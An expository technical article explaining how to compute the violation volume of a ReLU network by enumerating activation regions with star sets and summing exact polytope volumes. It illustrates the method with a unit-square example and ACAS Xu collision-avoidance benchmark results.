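# Measuring how much of a ReLU network's input space violates a specification by adding exact region volumes

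## Why the violating inputs of a ReLU network are polytopes whose volumes add

Neural network verification studies what a trained network does on every input in some range, not just the inputs someone has tested. The usual question is whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. Newer work measures how much of the range does. For ReLU networks, one of the most common kinds, the inputs that lead to forbidden outputs form finitely many polytopes, which are bounded sets with flat sides, like polygons but in any number of dimensions. These polytopes do not overlap, so their total volume is the sum of their individual volumes.

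This needs proof because a neural network is not a linear function, and the set of inputs that lead to a bad output can have a complicated shape.

### Fixing the switches

A ReLU network passes an input x, which is a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant called the bias. The unit then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, z), which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Reluplex*, an early paper on verifying such networks, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a unit active in the first case and inactive in the second. The output layer also computes weighted sums but does not apply ReLU.

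A weighted sum plus a constant is an affine function. The only part of a ReLU network that isn't affine is the switching of hidden units between on and off. An activation pattern lists which hidden units are on and which are off. Under a fixed pattern, each on unit outputs its weighted sum plus constant, z, and each off unit outputs 0. Both outputs are affine functions of the unit's inputs, and composing affine functions gives another affine function, so the whole network computes a single affine function.

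Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, write the collapse out layer by layer. Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and biases of layer k, and let Zₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Start with C₁ = W₁ and d₁ = b₁, and continue with

Cₖ = Wₖ Zₖ₋₁ Cₖ₋₁ and dₖ = Wₖ Zₖ₋₁ dₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

The values of z in layer k are then Cₖx + dₖ. The last C and d give the network's output, y = Cx + d.

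That formula is correct only for inputs that produce the pattern. An input does so exactly when, for every hidden unit, its entry of Cₖx + dₖ is above 0 if the pattern has the unit on and at most 0 if the pattern has it off. (Chaudhari and Moura print a minus sign before the constant in this condition, but the plus sign is correct under their own recursion.) These conditions identify the right inputs even though the formulas for later layers already assume the pattern being tested. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show this by induction in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's formulas hold whatever the pattern. If an input meets the first layer's conditions, the second layer's formulas are correct for it, and so on through the network.

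Each condition is a linear inequality in x, so the inputs that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that satisfy all the conditions form a convex set, the region of that pattern, and inside an input box this set is a polytope. Every input has exactly one pattern, so the regions are disjoint and together cover the whole input space.

A network with N hidden units has 2ᴺ conceivable patterns, but most contain no inputs. Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, trained a diabetes classifier with 22 hidden units, which allows about 4.2 million patterns, and found 127 of them in the training data. This is only a lower bound on the number of regions, since the dataset had just 768 records. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give a more general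 result for networks with random weights. They bound the average number of regions per unit of volume, and their estimate for the whole input space is roughly Nⁿ/n!, where n is the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the number of regions counted on two-dimensional slices stayed close to this estimate throughout training. For 300 units and 5 inputs, the formula gives about 20 billion regions, against 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable patterns. This average doesn't guarantee the count for any particular network, and 20 billion is still a lot of polytopes, but a small input box will intersect far fewer.

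### Adding the specification

A specification consists of an input box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and linear conditions that the network's output must meet on that box. Violations are easier to measure if we describe the bad outputs directly. Suppose an output y is bad when it satisfies all of the linear inequalities Hy ≤ g. On a region, y equals Cx + d, so the failure condition becomes H(Cx + d) ≤ g, which is also linear in x. Dingliwal and colleagues use this step to find inputs with a desired output, because a convex condition on the output, combined with the inequalities of a region, leaves a convex set of inputs. The same step works for undesired outputs.

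So for each pattern a there is a violating polytope Pₐ, the set of inputs in the box that satisfy the inequalities of the region and the failure condition as well. It may be empty. The violation volume is the sum over all patterns,

V = Σₐ vol(Pₐ),

and the violation rate is V divided by the volume of the box.

A network can violate some specifications in more than one way, for instance by making either of two outputs too high. A region can then contain several violating polytopes. If these overlap, adding their volumes would count some inputs more than once, so they must first be cut into pieces that don't overlap.

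The rate is usually more convenient than the volume because it doesn't depend on whether distance is measured in metres or feet. It is also the probability of a violation when the input is uniformly random over the box. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) studies the more general problem of bounding the probability of an unsafe output under a given distribution of inputs. For other distributions, the sum has the same form, but the integral of the probability density over each polytope replaces that polytope's volume.

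### An example on the unit square

Take a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The specification requires y ≤ 1/2, so an input violates it when y > 1/2. The first unit switches between active and inactive at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the second at the line x₁ = x₂. These lines are the diagonals of the square, and they cut it into four triangular regions, each with area 1/4.

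| h₁ | h₂ | Corners of the region | y on the region | Corners of the violating polytope | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | none | 0 |
| on | off | (0, 1), (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1/2, 1), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 1/16 |
| off | on | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) | x₁ − x₂ | (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 1/4) | 1/16 |
| on | on | (1, 0), (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 2x₁ − 1 | (3/4, 1/4), (1, 0), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 3/16 |

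When both units are off, the output is 0 and no input violates the specification. When only h₁ is on, a violation needs x₁ + x₂ > 3/2. The violating inputs in that region form a triangle with its base on the top edge of the square. The base is 1/2 and the height is 1/4, so the area is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. When only h₂ is on, the violating inputs form the mirror image of this triangle at the bottom edge. When both units are on, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁ − 1, so a violation needs x₁ > 3/4. The violating polytope is a trapezium whose vertical sides have lengths 1/2 and 1 and are 1/4 apart, so its area is (1/2 + 1)/2 × 1/4 = 3/16.

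The violation volume is therefore 0 + 1/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 = 5/16. Because the square has area 1, the violation rate is also 5/16, or 31.25%.

One can check this without patterns by slicing the square horizontally. For x₂ between 0 and 1/4, the violating inputs run from x₁ = 1/2 + x₂ to the right-hand edge and have an area of 3/32. By symmetry, the top quarter of the square adds another 3/32. For x₂ between 1/4 and 3/4, the violating inputs are those with x₁ > 3/4, which add 1/8. The total is again 5/16.

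The violating set as a whole is not convex, so no single polytope can describe it. The inputs (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) both give y = 0.6, but their midpoint, (0.6, 0.5), gives only 0.2. Dividing the set by pattern gives three pieces that we can measure with school geometry.

### Faces, flat regions and a possible double count

Neighbouring polytopes share faces. In the example, the segment from (3/4, 3/4) to (1, 1) is an edge of both the upper triangle and the trapezium. Strictly, it belongs to the triangle, because z for the second unit is 0 there and the unit is off. But a program that counted the segment in both would still compute 5/16, because a segment has no area.

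In general, two different patterns have a first layer in which they differ, and some unit there is on in one and off in the other. The patterns agree in all earlier layers, so they give the same affine formula for that unit's z. The formula is positive in one region and zero or negative in the other, so the regions can touch only where it equals zero. That set is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and its volume is zero.

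The formula for a unit's input z can be zero throughout a region. In a small two-input network that Stargalla and colleagues work through, one unit in the second hidden layer has z = 0 everywhere on the wedge where the first input is positive and the second is larger than the first. If "on" means z > 0, the unit is off there and the wedge is counted once. Software for linear programs (LPs), which optimise a linear function under linear constraints, generally handles constraints of the form z ≥ 0 but not z > 0. If a program loosens z > 0 to z ≥ 0, the wedge passes both the test for the unit being on and the test for it being off, so its area is added twice. Trained weights will seldom produce an exact zero over a whole wedge, but a program that adds volumes needs a rule for this case.

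The same small network has seven regions, of which only five have any area. The other two are rays, so dropping them doesn't change the total area. Papers differ on whether to count such flat regions, and Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of a "linear region" in use. Some of these merge neighbouring regions on which the network computes the same affine function, and Hanin and Rolnick point out that the merged pieces need not be convex. Region counts from different papers should therefore be compared with care. The violation volume is the same however finely the input space is divided.

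### The ACAS Xu networks and their properties

Most experiments on violation volume use the ACAS Xu networks, which Katz and colleagues introduced to verification. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that turned sensor readings into advice. They explored neural networks as a smaller replacement and ended up with 45, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 6 hidden layers of 50 units.

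The inputs describe the aircraft itself (the ownship) and one other (the intruder): the distance between them, ρ; the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, θ; the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, ψ; and their two speeds. The outputs are scores for five pieces of advice: clear-of-conflict (COC, meaning that no turn is necessary), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score marks the best action. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of 5 previous advisories and 9 values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Network 2,9, for example, is for the second advisory and the ninth time.

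Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Three matter most for measuring volumes.

| | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Intruder distant and much slower than the ownship | Intruder directly ahead and moving towards the ownship | Intruder directly ahead and moving away, but slower than the ownship |
| ρ (feet) | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
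| θ (radians) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ (radians) | any | at least 3.10 | 0 |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | at least 1,000 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | at most 60 | at least 960 | 700 to 800 |
| Requirement | COC score is not the maximal score | COC score is not the minimal score | COC score is not the minimal score |
| Networks tested | the 36 whose previous advisory was not COC | all except 1,7, 1,8 and 1,9 | all except 1,7, 1,8 and 1,9 |

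An input violates property 2 if the COC score is at least as high as each of the other four scores, and it violates property 3 or 4 if the COC score is at least as low as each of them. In each case four linear inequalities must all hold, so each region contains at most one violating polytope.

Property 2 originally required that COC never be the worst action when the intruder is far away and slow, but not all later papers keep to this wording. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the output as unsafe when the COC score is minimal, that is, when COC is the best action. Read literally, this reverses the specification and would classify the desired advice for a distant, slow intruder as a violation.

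Several limits in the table are open-ended, so the box needs outer limits, which can be taken from property 7 in the same list because its ranges are the widest: distances up to 60,760 feet, angles between −3.141592 and 3.141592, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200. With these limits, the box for property 2 takes up about 0.02% of the full input space. A violation rate of 2% on property 2 therefore means that about four in a million inputs in the full space violate it. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so its box has zero volume in five dimensions. To get a meaningful rate, one has to drop ψ and measure volume in the remaining four.

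Katz and colleagues reported that property 2 fails on 35 of the 36 networks, but two of those failures were not real, which leaves 33. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) traces the counterexamples on networks 4,2 and 5,3 to rounding, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) also attributes spurious counterexamples on two safe networks to a rounding bug. A failure of property 2 is not necessarily dangerous. Katz and colleagues note that it was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. Properties 3 and 4 held on all 42 networks in the original test, so their violation volume is zero there. Of the three networks left out of that test, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) lists 1,7 and 1,8 as violating property 3.

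### What a volume adds to a verdict

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for all 33 networks that fail property 2, whether the violating inputs fill a tenth of the box or a tiny fraction of it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give this as the main reason for counting violations. They also prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, so no method should be expected to be fast in every case. With a count, one can rank failing networks and pick the least bad, check during training whether violations are becoming rarer, or estimate how often an error will occur. A controller could also use the full list of polytopes to check each incoming input and override the network when the input falls inside one, a technique known as shielding.

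Ranking networks requires fairly precise violation rates, though. Marzari and colleagues used a randomised method to compute an interval for the property 2 violation rate of each of 34 networks, with at least 99% confidence in each interval. The intervals average 2.83 percentage points wide. The highest lower end is 2.35%, for network 2,7, and the lowest upper end is 2.50%, for network 3,2, so all 34 intervals contain the range from 2.35% to 2.50%. They therefore do not establish that any of these networks is worse than another, not even that network 2,7 is worse than network 3,3, which is safe according to the researchers' own run of a yes-or-no verifier. Adding exact region volumes for each network would rank them.

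## Finding every violating polytope with star sets

Adding up the volumes of the violating polytopes requires finding them all first. An ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns, too many to try one by one. The standard exact method passes the whole input box through the network, unit by unit, and splits a set in two only when a unit is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. The result is one set for each pattern that occurs in the box.

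This involves many matrix multiplications and cuts, so how the program stores the sets matters. Most of the work described here uses star sets. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues borrowed them from the verification of large linear systems.

### What a star set is

A star set has a centre c, a matrix V whose columns are called generators, and a list of linear constraints Aα ≤ q on a vector of coefficients α. It represents all the points

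x = c + Vα with Aα ≤ q.

A star set is a polytope of coefficients together with an affine map that sends each coefficient vector to a point in the set. For example, the unit square is the star with centre (0, 0), the identity matrix as V, and constraints that keep α₁ and α₂ between 0 and 1.

Applying an affine layer Wx + b to a star changes its centre to Wc + b and its generators to WV, and leaves its constraints unchanged. Cutting the star with a linear condition hx ≤ g leaves c and V unchanged and adds the constraint (hV)α ≤ g − hc. A star is empty if no α satisfies its constraints, which a program can check by solving an LP.

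A star keeps the same number of coefficients as it passes through the network, so the LPs stay small however wide the layers are. An ACAS Xu network has 50 units in each hidden layer, but its stars have only five coefficients, one per input.

### The algorithm

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) starts from a star with centre zero, the identity matrix as V and the input box as its constraints, so α is the network's input. The algorithm then repeats four steps for each hidden layer and finishes with a fifth.

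1. Apply the layer's weights and biases to c and V.
2. For each unit i, find the lowest and highest value of its z on the star. Since z = cᵢ + Vᵢα, where Vᵢ is row i of V, this takes two LPs, or a cheaper interval calculation if that already settles the sign.
3. If the lowest value is at least 0, the unit is on throughout and nothing changes. If the highest value is at most 0, the unit is off throughout, so set cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero.
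4. If the lowest value is below 0 and the highest above 0, make two copies of the star. Add the constraint z ≥ 0 to the first. Add z ≤ 0 to the second, and then set its cᵢ and Vᵢ to zero, because an off unit outputs 0.
5. After the output layer, add the conditions for a bad output, Hy ≤ g, which become (HV)α ≤ g − Hc. An LP shows whether any inputs are left.

The c and V after each affine layer are the same d and C as in Chaudhari and Moura's recursion. The star algorithm organises that recursion as a tree, so it processes the first hundred units only once for all patterns that agree on them, and it creates no branches for impossible combinations. It also adds no inequality for a unit that cannot change sign on a star, because that inequality would be redundant. The final polytope therefore usually has far fewer constraints than the network has units.

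In the worst case, the number of stars still doubles at every unit. Tran and colleagues show that the final check then requires solving 2ᴺ LPs for N hidden units, each with at most N + p + s constraints, where p constraints describe the input set and s describe the specification. For property 2, each LP has at most 300 + 10 + 4 = 314 constraints in five unknowns and is easy to solve, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of LPs.

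The strict inequalities in step 4 also prevent the double count described earlier, because the algorithm does not split a star on which a unit's z is zero throughout. Bak and colleagues describe another version of the test, which makes two copies of the star, adds z ≤ 0 to one and z ≥ 0 to the other, and checks whether each is feasible. If z is zero throughout the star, that version would keep both copies. This would not change a safe-or-unsafe verdict, but a sum of volumes would count the star twice.

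For the same reason, the algorithm doesn't produce flat regions. If the input box has positive volume and z takes both signs on a star, each half of the star has positive volume too. (This assumes exact arithmetic. LP solvers work with tolerances, which matter for very thin regions.)

### The unit square again

In the worked example, the hidden layer computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂. After the first affine layer, the star's centre is (−1, 0), its generators are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its constraints still describe the square.

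The first unit's z is −1 + α₁ + α₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the star splits along α₁ + α₂ = 1. The second unit's z is α₁ − α₂, which ranges from −1 to 1 on both halves, so each half splits again. The output layer adds the two hidden values, which leaves four stars with a single output coordinate. The last step adds y ≥ 1/2. (Including the boundary, y = 1/2, doesn't change any area.)

| h₁ | h₂ | Centre | Generators | Constraints besides the square | y ≥ 1/2 becomes |
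|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0, 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ ≤ α₂ | 0 ≥ 1/2, so the star is empty |
| on | off | −1 | 1, 1 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, α₁ ≤ α₂ | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 3/2 |
| off | on | 0 | 1, −1 | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ ≥ α₂ | α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1/2 |
| on | on | −1 | 2, 0 | α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, α₁ ≥ α₂ | α₁ ≥ 3/4 |

The constraints in the last three rows describe the two triangles and the trapezium found earlier, with areas 1/16, 1/16 and 3/16.

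### Why the volume has to be taken in input space

Exact reachability tools were built mainly to compute sets of outputs, but the size of the violating output set doesn't measure how much of the input space violates the specification. In the example, y takes every value from 0 to 1 when only h₁ is on, when only h₂ is on, and when both are on. Each of these three cases therefore gives the same interval of violating outputs, from 1/2 to 1. Adding the three lengths gives 3/2, and merging the intervals first gives 1/2, while the fraction of inputs that violate the specification is 5/16.

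Sets can also lose dimensions as they pass through the network. In the space of hidden values (h₁, h₂), the region with both units off shrinks to a point and the two regions with one unit on become line segments, so three quarters of the square is mapped to sets with no area. The remaining triangle doubles in area, from 1/4 to 1/2, because the first layer's weight matrix has determinant −2.

The mistake is easier to make with ACAS Xu networks because they have five inputs and five outputs, so an output set can have nonzero five-dimensional volume. But the network's affine map stretches or shrinks each region by a different factor. If fewer than five units are active in any hidden layer, the output set is flat and its five-dimensional volume is zero.

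Affine layers and projections change only a star's centre c and generators V, so each coefficient vector α in a final star still corresponds to the input it started as. The constraints therefore define exactly the inputs that took that path and produced a bad output, which Tran and colleagues state as a theorem. Combining the final constraints of each star that reaches the unsafe set with the *original* centre and generators gives a polytope of violating inputs. They call the union of these polytopes the complete counter input set, and its volume is the violation volume.

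A program may also start from the center of the box, with half the width of each side as a generator and every coefficient between −1 and 1. Multiplying the volume in α by the determinant of the original V then gives the volume in input units. The violation rate doesn't require the determinant, since it is the volume in α divided by 2ⁿ for n inputs.

For property 4, the heading ψ is fixed and the volumes are four-dimensional, so the star must have no generator for ψ. This is easy to miss because a safety check still works with the extra generator. *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) reports five coefficients for its exact stars on property 4.

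Approximate star methods can't be used to compute a volume this way. They keep a single star and, instead of splitting at a unit whose z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, add a new coefficient for the unit's output. Three constraints confine that coefficient to the triangle around the ReLU function: it must be at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). On the 13 ACAS Xu networks for which Antal and colleagues give details on property 4, the approximate stars ended up with 33 to 102 coefficients. Most of these coefficients are not inputs, and the stars include combinations of coefficient values that the network never produces.

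### The earlier method: storing polyhedra

Before using star sets, the same research group ran the same splitting procedure on polyhedra stored as lists of inequalities. In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and Manzanas Lopez (2019) computed exact output sets of ACAS Xu networks this way, as unions of tens to hundreds of polyhedra.

A polyhedron stored as inequalities is easy to cut but hard to send through an affine layer. The program generally has to find the polyhedron's corners, map each one, and then work out which inequalities describe the result. With a star, it multiplies two matrices instead. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, name the conversions between inequalities and corners, along with the affine mapping itself, as the main obstacles to using the polyhedron method on larger problems.

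In the 2019 comparison, which gave each method 90 cores, the polyhedron method reached its one-hour limit on 7 of 17 ACAS Xu problems. The star-set method was 36 to 80 times faster on the other 10.

A second drawback of explicit polyhedra for measuring volumes is that a polyhedron in output space does not record which inputs it came from. A program could store the activation pattern with each polyhedron and work backwards, but a star's constraints already contain this information.

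### First results on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues ran their 17 problems, drawn from properties 1, 2 and 3, on an Amazon cloud machine with 96 cores and 384 GB of memory. The exact star method took between 6 seconds and 25 minutes per problem and was on average 19 times faster than Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex.

That speed came from the 90 cores. On property 3 with network 2,8, the method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while Reluplex took 653 seconds. The work parallelizes well because stars can be processed independently after a split. On average, 95% of the time went on computing the stars and 5% on checking them against the unsafe outputs.

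The experiment closest to a volume computation used a made-up specification because network 2,8 satisfies property 3. The researchers kept that property's input box and called an output bad if the COC score was at least 15.8 and the strong-right score at most 15.09. Of the 421 stars in the reachable set, 60 contained bad outputs, and building the complete counter input set from them took just under a second. The researchers plotted this set but did not measure its volume. To compute a violation rate, they would have needed only the volumes of those 60 polytopes.

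The property 2 results in this paper are harder to use because it lists networks 1,3; 2,1; 2,2; 2,3; and 5,1 as safe, while Bak and colleagues found violations on all five. The input boxes were probably different. Katz and colleagues gave properties 1 and 2 the same box, and in the 2020 measurements, analysing network 1,3 over that box takes about three times as long as analysing network 1,1. In the 2019 table, however, network 1,3 took 77 seconds on property 2, while network 1,1 took 1,481 seconds on property 1. A smaller box for property 2 would explain both the shorter time and the safe results.

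### Speed-ups that keep the sum intact

Bak and colleagues' tool, nnenum, made exact enumeration practical on a laptop. They added one improvement at a time and measured all 180 combinations of the 45 networks with properties 1 to 4. The table gives the results for property 3 on network 3,2. This network satisfies the property, so every run had to go through every region in the box.

| Version | What changes | Seconds |
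|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Breadth-first search, sign test by copying the star | 578 |
| Depth-first search | Follows one star to the output before starting the next | 537 |
| Bounds | Finds the lowest and highest z instead of copying | 226 |
| Sample point | Keeps one known input per star, which often saves one of the two LPs | 117 |
| Zonotope test | Tries a cheap interval bound before any LP | 53 |
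| Early bounds | Bounds all units of a layer before splitting on any | 40 |
| Contraction | Tightens the interval bounds after each split | 36 |
| 12 threads | Shares the stars among processor threads | 8 |

If the sample point makes z positive, then z is positive somewhere on the star, so one LP is enough to check whether it can also be negative.

The zonotope test is often cheaper still. A zonotope is the image of a box under an affine map, which here means the star without the constraints from its splits. If each coefficient αⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the lowest z on the zonotope is

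cᵢ + Σⱼ min(Vᵢⱼlⱼ, Vᵢⱼuⱼ),

and the highest is the same with max. This takes a handful of multiplications. The zonotope contains the star, so if z has only one sign on the zonotope it has only that sign on the star, and no LP is necessary. If the answer is unclear, nnenum solves the LP after all.

As splits accumulate, the star shrinks and the box around it becomes too loose, so contraction tightens the box. Bak and colleagues tried a thorough version, which finds the smallest box around the star with two LPs per coefficient, and a quick one, which looks only at the newest constraint and needs no LP. In the unit square, for example, the region where only h₂ is on satisfies α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 and α₂ ≤ α₁, so α₂ can't exceed 1/2. The thorough version finds this limit, but the quick version misses it because it considers one constraint at a time and neither alone tightens the box. On the ACAS Xu networks,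 the quick version was still faster overall because its bounds take so little computation. On network 3,2 it took 36 seconds, against 59 for the thorough version.

None of these changes alters which regions the program visits or the constraints that define them, so they are all compatible with a full sum. Bak and colleagues give times and some region counts but no LP totals, so the saving in LPs shows only in the running time. For property 9 on network 3,3, nnenum and the older NNV tool both went through 338,600 regions, as expected if the changes leave the regions the same. nnenum took 88 seconds and NNV took about three and a half hours.

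### Stopping early, and skipping what is safe

The verifier nnenum stops at the first violation, because one counterexample is enough to show that the network violates the specification. Stopping early is also the main reason depth-first search did so well across the whole benchmark. But the polytopes found by then are an arbitrary part of the total, so their volume gives only a lower bound on the violation volume. To compute the full sum, the program has to store each violating polytope and keep searching.

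The times for violated properties therefore can't be used to estimate how long a full enumeration would take. On property 2, nnenum finished network 2,2 in 0.8 seconds, most of which was Python's startup time.

The published runs on property 1 provide a way around this. Property 1 has the same input box as property 2 and requires only that the COC score stay below 1,500. All 45 networks satisfy it, so every run went through every region in the box. For the 36 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested property 2, these runs took between 21 and 408 seconds each, and about 73 minutes in total, on the laptop with six cores and 32 GB of memory. Two of the 36 networks confirm the match, because nnenum also found them safe on property 2 and took almost the same time on both properties. Network 3,3 took 83 seconds on property 2 and 84 on property 1, and network 4,2 took 125 and 124.

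Finding every violating polytope for property 2 on all the networks takes an hour or two on a 2020 laptop. Network 4,2 has 484,555 regions in the box. A single thread processed them in 655 seconds, or about 1.4 milliseconds per region, and a 48-core cloud server took about 15 seconds.

The same figures are relevant to network 5,3. Earlier work attributed its reported violation of property 2 to rounding, but Bak and colleagues list it as unsafe. On a single thread, nnenum took 141 seconds to find the violation, and a complete pass over the same box takes 143 seconds. It had searched nearly everything before it found a bad input, which suggests that the violating set, if it is real, occupies very few regions. The three other tools in the comparison ran out of time on this problem, and nnenum does not guard against rounding errors in its LPs. Computing the exact volume of the violating set would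 be more informative than another safe or unsafe verdict.

A different shortcut does preserve the sum, although it is not among the improvements in the 2020 paper. Partway through the network, a program can take one star and run the approximate method on the remaining layers. If the resulting set contains no bad outputs, no input in that star violates the specification, so the star contributes exactly zero and the program can drop it without splitting it further. Conversely, if every output in the approximate set is bad, the program can add the volume of the whole star at once. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, a set of slides on these methods, proposes in general terms combining splitting with overapproximation, and describes choosing between them as the challenge.

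This saves more when the outputs are farther from the limit. Property 1 is an extreme case because the COC score on network 1,1 never reaches 1, and the limit is 1,500. Neurify, a verifier that relies on approximate bounds, proved the property there in 0.1 seconds, while nnenum took 10 seconds. When the outputs come close to the limit, the approximation fails and the program has to split anyway. Running the approximate star method once on the whole box settled only 68 of the 180 problems.

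Larger input boxes are still a problem. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum spent about 100 minutes going through hundreds of millions of regions before it found a violation. Bak and colleagues also consider enumeration the wrong approach for image networks with thousands of units, unless the input set is very small.

### What current tools offer

The 2019 work grew into NNV, a MATLAB toolbox. Tran and colleagues introduced it in 2020 and state that its exact star method can construct the complete set of counterexamples when a network violates a specification. On four cores of a desktop computer, the exact method took 1,371 seconds for property 3 on all 45 networks and 470 seconds for property 4. The paper's results table lists 42 of the 45 networks as unsafe, but its labels appear to be reversed. The correct reading is 42 safe and 3 unsafe, which agrees with Bak and colleagues,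 who found that networks 1,7, 1,8 and 1,9 violate both properties.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which still includes exact star analysis. The paper lists counterexample generation as a feature but does not mention complete counterexample sets. Users can still extract the violating polytopes, because the exact stars contain everything needed to build a complete set.

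Speed is a bigger concern. In the 2026 tests, on a 24-core machine with a 15-minute limit per problem, the exact method timed out on 9 of 20 problems for property 3 and 8 of 20 for property 4. It is unclear why it did worse than the 2020 version, which finished all 45 networks on property 3 in 23 minutes. Most of the new features in NNV3 are for other kinds of network. For networks too large for exact analysis, it adds a sampling mode that gives a probabilistic guarantee about the outputs but does not list the polytopes.

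Antal and colleagues offer an open-source alternative in C++, built on the HyPro library. They could not compare it with NNV because they had no MATLAB licence. On property 4, their exact method found between 542 and 13,143 stars per network for the 13 networks they describe in detail, and took at most about three minutes with eight threads. On property 1, it averaged almost ten hours per network, compared with under two minutes for nnenum. On property 2, it exceeded the 48-hour limit for three networks.

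They also built a complete counterexample set for a small thermostat controller with two inputs and 20 hidden units. The exact analysis produced four stars. They picked a point from the counterexample set, ran the network on it, and confirmed that the controller turned the heating on when it should have been off. A volume program could run the same test on every polytope it finds with almost no added computation.

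## What it costs to measure a region compared with finding it

The enumeration step produces a list of violating polytopes, each described by linear inequalities. These make it easy to test whether a point lies inside a polytope, but they don't give its volume. To compute that, a program generally needs the polytope's corners, and the number of corners rises steeply with the number of inputs. The work per polytope is small for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. It is infeasible for an image network with hundreds of inputs, even if the network has so few units that a program can list all its regions.

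### From inequalities to a volume

For a polytope in d dimensions, the volume step runs as follows.

1. Collect the inequalities: the limits of the input box, one inequality for each split on the way to the final star, and the conditions for a bad output.
2. Remove the redundant ones. To test an inequality aα ≤ q, maximise aα subject to all the other inequalities, which takes one LP. If the maximum is at most q, the inequality excludes nothing and can go.
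3. Find the vertices, or corners. A vertex is a point where at least d of the boundaries meet and which satisfies every inequality.
4. Cut the polytope into simplices. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three, and in general the convex hull of d + 1 points that don't all lie in one hyperplane.
5. Add up the volumes of the simplices. A simplex with corners v₀, …, v_d has volume |det(v₁ − v₀, …, v_d − v₀)| / d!, a formula that *Volume of Hypercubes Clipped by Hyperplanes and Combinatorial Identities* (2015) gives in a short review of exact methods.

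The program has to remove redundant inequalities one at a time. If the same inequality appears twice, each copy is redundant given the other, and dropping both would enlarge the polytope.

*On the volume of the polytope of doubly stochastic matrices* describes a standard method for cutting a polytope into simplices. The method starts with any vertex and takes the facets (the faces with one dimension fewer than the polytope) that don't contain it. It cuts each of those facets into simplices in the same way, then adds the chosen vertex to every simplex.

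### Measuring the triangle in the unit square

In the worked example, the region where only h₁ is on contains a violating triangle at the top edge of the square. Its star has seven inequalities:

α₁ ≥ 0, α₁ ≤ 1, α₂ ≥ 0, α₂ ≤ 1, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1, α₁ ≤ α₂ and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 3/2.

Solving seven LPs reduces these inequalities to three. The other inequalities force α₁ + α₂ to be at least 3/2, so α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 is redundant. They also force α₁ to be at least 1/2 and α₂ to be at least 3/4, so both lower limits are redundant. The inequality α₁ ≤ 1 is also redundant because it follows from α₁ ≤ α₂ ≤ 1, although its line touches the triangle at a corner. The remaining three are all necessary, since removing any one of them would make the set unbounded.

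The three remaining lines meet in pairs at (1/2, 1), (1, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). Each point satisfies the third inequality, so these are the vertices. The triangle is already a simplex. The edges from (3/4, 3/4) to the other two vertices are (−1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4). Their determinant is −1/16 − 1/16 = −1/8, and dividing its absolute value by 2! gives 1/16, as before.

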